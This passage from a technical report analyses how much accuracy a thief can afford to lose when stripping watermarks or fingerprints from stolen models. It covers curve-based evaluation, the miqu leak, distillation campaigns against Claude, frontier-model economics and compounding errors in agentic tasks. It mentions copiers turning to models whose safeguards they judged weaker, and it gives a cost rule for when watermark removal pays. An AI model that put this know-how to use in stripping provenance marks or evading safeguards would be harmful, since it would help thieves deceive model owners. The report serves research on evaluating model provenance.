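The quality grades also have a weakness, because a language model assigned them and no human graders checked them. Li and colleagues did screen the outputs for failures such as empty or endlessly repetitive text, and found 254 failed outputs. Of these, 32 had counted as successes at grade 2, 20 at grade 3 and five at grade 4. LLMP still led after the failed outputs were excluded.

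### Whole curves or a single limit

The verdicts in the first table all follow from two numbers, the accuracy before the attack and the points lost. Readers can apply their own limit if a study publishes both numbers, but not if it publishes only "removed" or "not removed". The most useful figure is the smallest loss at which any attack removed the watermark, though a better attack might remove it with an even smaller loss.

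A single figure for accuracy loss still assumes a fixed decision threshold. A curve avoids this by showing the lowest watermark score that any attack reached at each level of accuracy loss. Readers can then choose both the accuracy limit and the decision threshold. They can also see whether the score falls steeply near the limit, in which case a small change in the limit would reverse the verdict. *HDMark* plots accuracy and recovered bits for every strength of four attacks, and Nasery and colleagues plot utility against attack success for language-model fingerprints.

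Lukas and colleagues also plot lost accuracy against the remaining watermark score, but with one point for each scheme, to find the schemes that no other scheme beats on both measures. On CIFAR-10 these are the entangled watermark, Content and DeepMarks, and on ImageNet the only one is the entangled watermark. In principle this comparison doesn't need a utility limit, but the owner and the thief had already chosen their settings under the five-point rule.

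The usual objection to curves is that some people need a yes or no answer. A company that buys a watermarking product has to decide whether to rely on it, and a court has to decide whether one model is a copy of another. A fixed limit also makes products comparable and prevents a seller from picking the most favorable point on the curve after seeing the results.

That is a good reason for buyers to agree on a limit before anyone runs the attacks. It applies less well to a court, which has a particular suspect model in front of it. If the check finds the watermark, the utility limit is irrelevant. If it doesn't, the defendant may argue that the missing watermark shows the model isn't a copy. The strength of that argument depends on how much accuracy the model would have lost if someone had removed the watermark. Suppose the suspect model is three points less accurate than the owner's. If known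 attacks can remove the watermark while reducing accuracy by only one point, its absence proves very little, but if every known attack lowers accuracy by at least 15 points, its absence is fairly good evidence that the model has another origin. The court would still reach a yes or a no, but it would need the curve to do so, because it has to consider removal at the suspect model's own accuracy loss.

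## What the thief of a frontier language model can afford to lose

A model from the French company Mistral leaked in 2024 as miqu-1-70b. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Quantising had compressed the model by storing its weights less precisely, but Mensch's description suggests that the watermark was still in them.

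People still wanted the leaked copy of miqu. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in the first community tests, miqu matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open-source model, on most measures. Anyone could download Mixtral, so a thief removing miqu's watermark could give up only miqu's lead over it, and on some tests miqu had no lead. If removing the watermark lowered quality further, the thief would have had a worse model than the free one, and a legal risk as well.

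### Pangu and Qwen

The value of concealing a model's origin is harder to estimate when its maker gives the model away. In July 2025, an anonymous author using the name HonestAGI accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. The author had compared the models' attention parameters, a kind of natural fingerprint, and found a correlation of 0.927, as Zhang (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost. The author also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy.

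Huawei's research division denied the accusation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. A copyright notice can show where some of the code came from, but not the weights. A correlation of 0.927 has to be compared with the correlations between models known to be unrelated, just as a watermark test needs a decision threshold.

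Anyone who hid the origin of an open-weight model would gain no accuracy, because they could run the same model openly and credit its maker. They would gain only the claim to have built it themselves. A company that wants to prove its independence might give up several points of accuracy for that claim, but benchmark scores can't measure the claim's value.

### Copies made through a model's answers

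In 2026, American laboratories reported campaigns to copy their models on a much larger scale. The copiers didn't have the weights, so they used model extraction, which the industry calls distillation. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By September the company had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives these figures for five of them:

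| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Of the other two, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a service that resold access to the model, apparently to collect such records itself.

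OpenAI described a similar campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026. The operators wanted the model's internal reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from its answers. OpenAI blamed Moonshot, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

These accusations come from the companies' competitors and from the US government. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who says that distillation is standard practice and that the allegations are meant to hold China back. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

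It isn't clear how much the copied answers helped. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in skills such as coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it doesn't say how large the gains were. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) write in a joint advisory on the campaigns that copying made development significantly faster and cheaper.

As with copied classifiers, these copiers gain whatever the answers add to the model they would have built anyway, so the result can be well below the source model and still be worth the trouble. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scored 79% as high as Claude Opus 5.5 on a broad index in October 2026. It would fail the 90% rule as a copy of Opus, yet it was the best model of its kind. (The scores don't show how much of its ability, if any, came from copying.)

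### When the loss is negative

A thief who has the weights can also improve the model by training it further. The leaked Mistral model shows how much this can help, although its training involved no theft. Mistral built it this way from Llama 2, an open-weight Meta model, and it competed with Mistral's own later work.

Removing a watermark can also improve a model. When Gloaguen and colleagues trained a watermarked model on ordinary web text, its perplexity improved slightly while most of the watermark in its text disappeared. The stealing loss can therefore be negative, which satisfies any limit on lost utility.

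Watermark removal can reduce a model's performance even if the surrogate outperforms the source model. Suppose a stolen model scores 50 on some test. Further training for the thief's own purposes would raise its score to 56, but training that also suppresses the watermark raises it only to 53. The stealing loss is −3 points because the surrogate scores three points higher than the source model, but it still scores three points lower than it would have without the removal.

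An evaluator who wants to measure how much removal degrades the model should therefore give the source model the same extra training without the attack, and compare the surrogate with the result. The thief's decision, however, depends on whether an unwatermarked model that scores 53 is better than the other models available.

### When removal pays

Nasery and colleagues came close to making this comparison when they assumed that the thief has no equally good model, but they didn't turn the assumption into a limit. The following rule is this report's synthesis and doesn't come from any of the studies. Removal pays if

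value of surrogate − cost of theft − cost of removal > value of alternative − cost of alternative.

The alternative is the best model the thief could get without the theft, and its cost is the price of training, buying or downloading it. Rearranging gives the largest loss of value that still leaves the thief ahead:

affordable loss = (value of source model − value of alternative) + cost of alternative − cost of theft − cost of removal.

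The rule applies to a thief who is still deciding whether to steal the model. Once the thief has the weights, the cost of stealing them no longer counts, so the thief can accept a somewhat larger loss. Someone who finds a leaked model on the internet is in the same position.

A thief can also keep the watermark and risk detection, so the loss in usefulness they will accept to remove it is limited by that risk as well as by the quality of the next-best model. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the owner will identify the model, and that this would cost the thief $1 million. The expected cost is $50,000, so a thief who cares only about the average outcome won't give up more than $50,000 in value to remove the watermark, even if the next-best model is far worse.

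One of the copying campaigns involved a comparison of this kind. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Getting at the stronger model's abilities had become too much trouble, so Zhipu's staff turned to an older Claude model and another laboratory's leading model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker.

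### An ImageNet classifier

The rule allows almost no loss for a thief who has ImageNet's pictures and labels. At the prices in the 2021 test, that thief can train an equally good classifier for about $43, so the stolen model has no advantage in quality. Removing the watermark by transfer learning costs about $10. Even if the theft cost nothing, the thief could afford to lose only $33 of the model's value ($43 − $10).

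How much accuracy the thief can give up to save $33 depends on the thief's business. If each point of accuracy is worth $2,000, the saving makes up for a loss of less than 0.02 points, which is far too small to measure. A five-point loss would cost this thief $10,000.

A thief who has the pictures but not the labels can afford to lose much more. At a hypothetical price of one cent for each of the 1.28 million labels, training a model honestly would cost $12,800 for labels and $43 for training. Removing the watermark costs $10, so the thief can afford to lose $12,833, or 6.4 points.

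| Thief | Cost of an equal model | Affordable loss in money | Affordable loss in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the labels | $43 | $33 | under 0.02 points |
| Must buy the labels | $12,843 | $12,833 | 6.4 points |

The five-point limit is close to the second figure only because of the invented prices. If each label cost a tenth of a cent, the acceptable loss would be about 0.7 points.

### A frontier model

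Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, have no equally cheap substitute. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, published a new version of its Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026. The index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, while the best models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights.

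Suppose a thief has stolen a model that scores 58. The table shows how many points the model could lose before each alternative became just as good, ignoring all costs.

| Alternative | Score | Points the thief can lose | Share of 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access to the same model | 58 | 0 | 0% |
| Paid access to GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| Paid access to Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 8 | 14% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, once downloadable | 46 | 12 | 21% |
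| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or GLM-5.3, downloaded | 32 | 26 | 45% |

If a thief can't or won't buy access and must run a model privately, the stolen model could lose 26 points before it scored no higher than the best one available for download. The 90% rule would allow a loss of only 5.8 points, so a surrogate that scored 45 would count as a failed removal, although it would be 13 points better than any model the thief could download.

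The answer is very different for a thief who could buy access to the model. Stealing it saves them only the price of that access and gives them privacy and freedom from the provider's restrictions. The large figures in the table apply to thieves who can't buy access, such as companies in countries where the developers don't sell.

The costs of theft and removal reduce the loss the thief can accept. If each index point is worth $1 million to the thief, and theft and removal together cost $4 million, the thief only breaks even with a downloaded model after losing 26 − 4 = 22 points, so the surrogate must score more than 36.

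The thief could instead train an equally good model honestly. With the same numbers, this beats downloading only if it costs less than $26 million, the value of the extra 26 points. Reliable figures for the cost of training frontier models are scarce. DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million is for a model from December 2024, and the NSA, CISA and FBI call it misleading because it omits the cost of data copied from other models.

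Even that disputed figure is about 130,000 times the cost of training the ImageNet classifier, and matching the leading model of late 2026 would presumably cost far more. The thief can accept large losses because frontier models are expensive to reproduce. If someone could match the leading model for $5.6 million, the largest loss the thief could accept would fall from 22 points to 1.6.

The calculation treats every index point as equally valuable, which is surely wrong. The step from 32 to 36 may add little that customers will pay for, while the step from 50 to 58 may make new kinds of work possible. If most of the value is near the top of the scale, the thief can afford to lose fewer points than the table suggests.

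The loss a thief can tolerate also depends on how much computing the thief can pay for. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest effort setting but only 35 at its lowest, and that the highest setting cost about ten times as much per task. A thief who had to run the stolen model at low effort for lack of processors would lead the best downloadable models at their highest setting by only three points. A thief who normally ran the model below its highest setting could recover some of the quality lost in removal by raising the effort, but this would take more computing time.

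### Small errors over a long task

The main argument against such generous limits is that a small loss of reliability at each step can become a large loss over a long task. A language model that works as an agent takes many steps to finish one job, such as reading files, writing code and running tests. If every step has to succeed, and the steps fail independently, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* finishes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ.

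| Steps | Success at 99% per step | Success at 98% per step | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 60% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 36% |
| 200 | 13% | 2% | 13% |

If watermark removal lowered the model's reliability per step from 99% to 98%, it would pass any single-step test that allows a loss of one percentage point or more. But on tasks of 100 steps, the thief would lose almost two thirds of the model's successes. To keep 90% of the original successes, the thief could let reliability per step fall only to about 98.9%.

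The same arithmetic makes the thief's lead over free models look more fragile. Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the tests in the index, gives an agent scientific tasks to do on a computer and counts a task only if the result passes every check. Artificial Analysis reports a score of 63% for GPT-6 Astra, the best model, and 13% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best one with released weights. If each task consisted of 100 independent steps, those scores would correspond to success rates of 99.5% and 98.0% per step. If removing the watermark from a stolen GPT-6 Astra lowered its success rate per step by 1.6 points, the thief would lose the whole 50-point lead.

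Real tasks don't have 100 equal steps, though, and agents can correct their mistakes. If both models catch and fix half of their errors, their success rates at 100 steps rise from 37% and 13% to 61% and 37%, and the damaged model keeps 60% of the original's successes instead of 36%. This helps the thief less if the attack has also made the model worse at spotting errors.

A thief can also try again. An agent that succeeds 37% of the time needs 2.7 attempts on average, and one that succeeds 13% of the time needs 7.5. If the thief can easily tell whether an attempt worked, as is often the case when a program either runs or crashes, they can get the same results by paying nearly three times as much for computing. Repeated attempts don't help if a failure is hard to recognise or does damage that can't be undone.

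The other scores in the index don't simply confirm the compounding argument. On FrontierCode 2.0, where an agent must change a real program well enough for its maintainer to accept the change, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and the leader 46%. It therefore scored 61% as high as the leader there but only 21% as high on Terminal-Bench-Science, although both tests require many steps and reject work that fails one essential check. The difference presumably depends more on what the models had learned than on how long the tasks were.

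Comparing two different models can't establish what a removal attack does to one of them. That would require testing the same model before and after the attack on tasks of increasing length. The fingerprint-removal tests by Nasery and colleagues and in *MEraser* didn't include this comparison.

### What the thief wants the model for

A thief who resells access has the most reason to remove a watermark, because the owner can buy access too and send the secret queries. The thief's customers could instead pay for GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55 at an average of $1.27 per index task, so they would want a discount for a surrogate that scored 50. The thief paid nothing for training and so can offer a discount, but still has to pay for the processors that run the model.

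A reseller can accept a larger loss of quality where customers can't buy the original. Anthropic describes intermediaries who sell access to Claude in countries where the company doesn't offer it. Customers there would weigh the surrogate against downloadable models and what the intermediaries charge. Customers may also not know which model they are using. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. Those answers came from an undamaged model, but if a reseller substituted a damaged surrogate, some customers might not notice the loss for a long time.

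The index average hardly matters to a thief with one narrow task. The next table compares the leading closed model with the best open-weight one on four of the index's tests. It counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its weights were still unreleased.

| Test | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond, difficult expert questions | 68% | 37% | 31 |
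| Terminal-Bench-Science, scientific work | 63% | 34% | 29 |
| CritPt v2, hard physics problems | 72% | 45% | 27 |
| FrontierCode 2.0, changes to real programs | 46% | 28% | 18 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on a fifth test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of every closed model. Once Kimi's weights were available, a thief who cared only about that kind of work would have no reason to steal a closed model, even one that watermark removal had not degraded. The newsletter Interconnects argues that prices for a task fall dramatically once an open model can do it. The best closed models keep their value by making new tasks possible.

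A thief with a narrow purpose can also tolerate more damage, as with the lost classes in the 2021 test. If someone wants a stolen model only for physics problems, its average score could fall by 20 points, enough to fail the 90% rule, while its physics score barely changes.

A state that uses a stolen model in secret is in the opposite position from the reseller. It may be unable to buy access on acceptable terms, or unwilling to send its questions to a foreign company, so its alternative may be a downloadable model that scores 26 points lower. In that case, the stolen model could lose almost 26 points and still be the better one. But the owner can't query a model on a closed government network or inspect its weights, so the risk of detection is close to zero, and the state has little reason to give up even one point to remove the watermark.

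This changes if the state expects to share the model with allies, release it through a company, or lose control of it in another leak, because each would give the owner a chance to examine it. The acceptable loss of usefulness would then depend mainly on how much the state would be harmed if the owner proved the theft, and that harm may be more diplomatic than financial.

### How quickly open-weight models catch up

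Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones vary. The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026, or eight points on its own index of model capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, puts the lag at nearly ten months in December 2024 and about two to three and a half months more recently.

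The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates their models' scores. In the new version of the Artificial Analysis index, which relies more on private material, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from three points to 12. A thief's own tasks are private too, so the larger gap is probably the better guide to what the stolen model is worth.

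A lag in months also shows how long a stolen model stays valuable. Eight points in four months is about two points a month on the Epoch index, if progress is steady. A thief who steals the leading model has about four months before a free one equals it. If removing the watermark lowers the model's score by two points, the thief loses one of those months. If the removal also takes a month to carry out, two months are left.

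Open-weight models improve unevenly, however. On the Artificial Analysis index, the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would cut the loss a thief could tolerate from 26 points to 12 in a single day. The surrogate that scored 45 would go from 13 points better than the best downloadable model to one point worse. The thief would then have no use for it, even though its watermark would be just as thoroughly removed.

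A thief can slow this decline by continuing to train the stolen model, but the cost of that training belongs on the left side of the rule. The owner can also make stealing less worthwhile. Anthropic says that Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, which makes the records that copiers collect less useful for training. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers for the same reason. These measures lower the value of the surrogate even if nobody checks it for a watermark.

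### The case for one common limit

If every study set its limit on quality loss by the thief's next-best alternative, the results would be very hard to compare. One study might assume that the thief can buy access to a model three points below the stolen one, and another that the thief can only download a model 26 points below. An attack that lost ten points would fail in the first study and succeed in the second. A reader who saw only the verdicts might conclude that the second study had found a better attack or tested a weaker watermark.

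Authors would also have a lot of freedom in choosing their assumptions. Nobody knows exactly what a frontier model is worth to a thief, what the theft would cost or how likely detection is, and a small change in any of these estimates can change whether removal counts as a success. Someone who wanted a watermark to look strong could assume that the thief has excellent alternatives to the stolen model. A fixed limit such as 90% requires no such assumptions, and anyone can apply it to published scores.

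A limit based on the downloadable models of October 2026 would also need revision as soon as a better one appeared, and earlier results would go out of date even though neither the watermark nor the attack had changed. To tell whether attacks are improving from year to year, researchers need a standard that doesn't change when new models are released.

A common limit can serve that purpose even if the number is arbitrary, just as crash-testing every car at the same speed lets buyers compare them, though real crashes happen at many speeds. But studies that use the same limit are comparable only if they also measure utility with the same tests. The October version of the Artificial Analysis index kept only four of its nine tests unchanged from the previous version, because some of the old ones had become too easy for models, so a 10% loss on the new index is a different amount of damage from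 a 10% loss on the old one.
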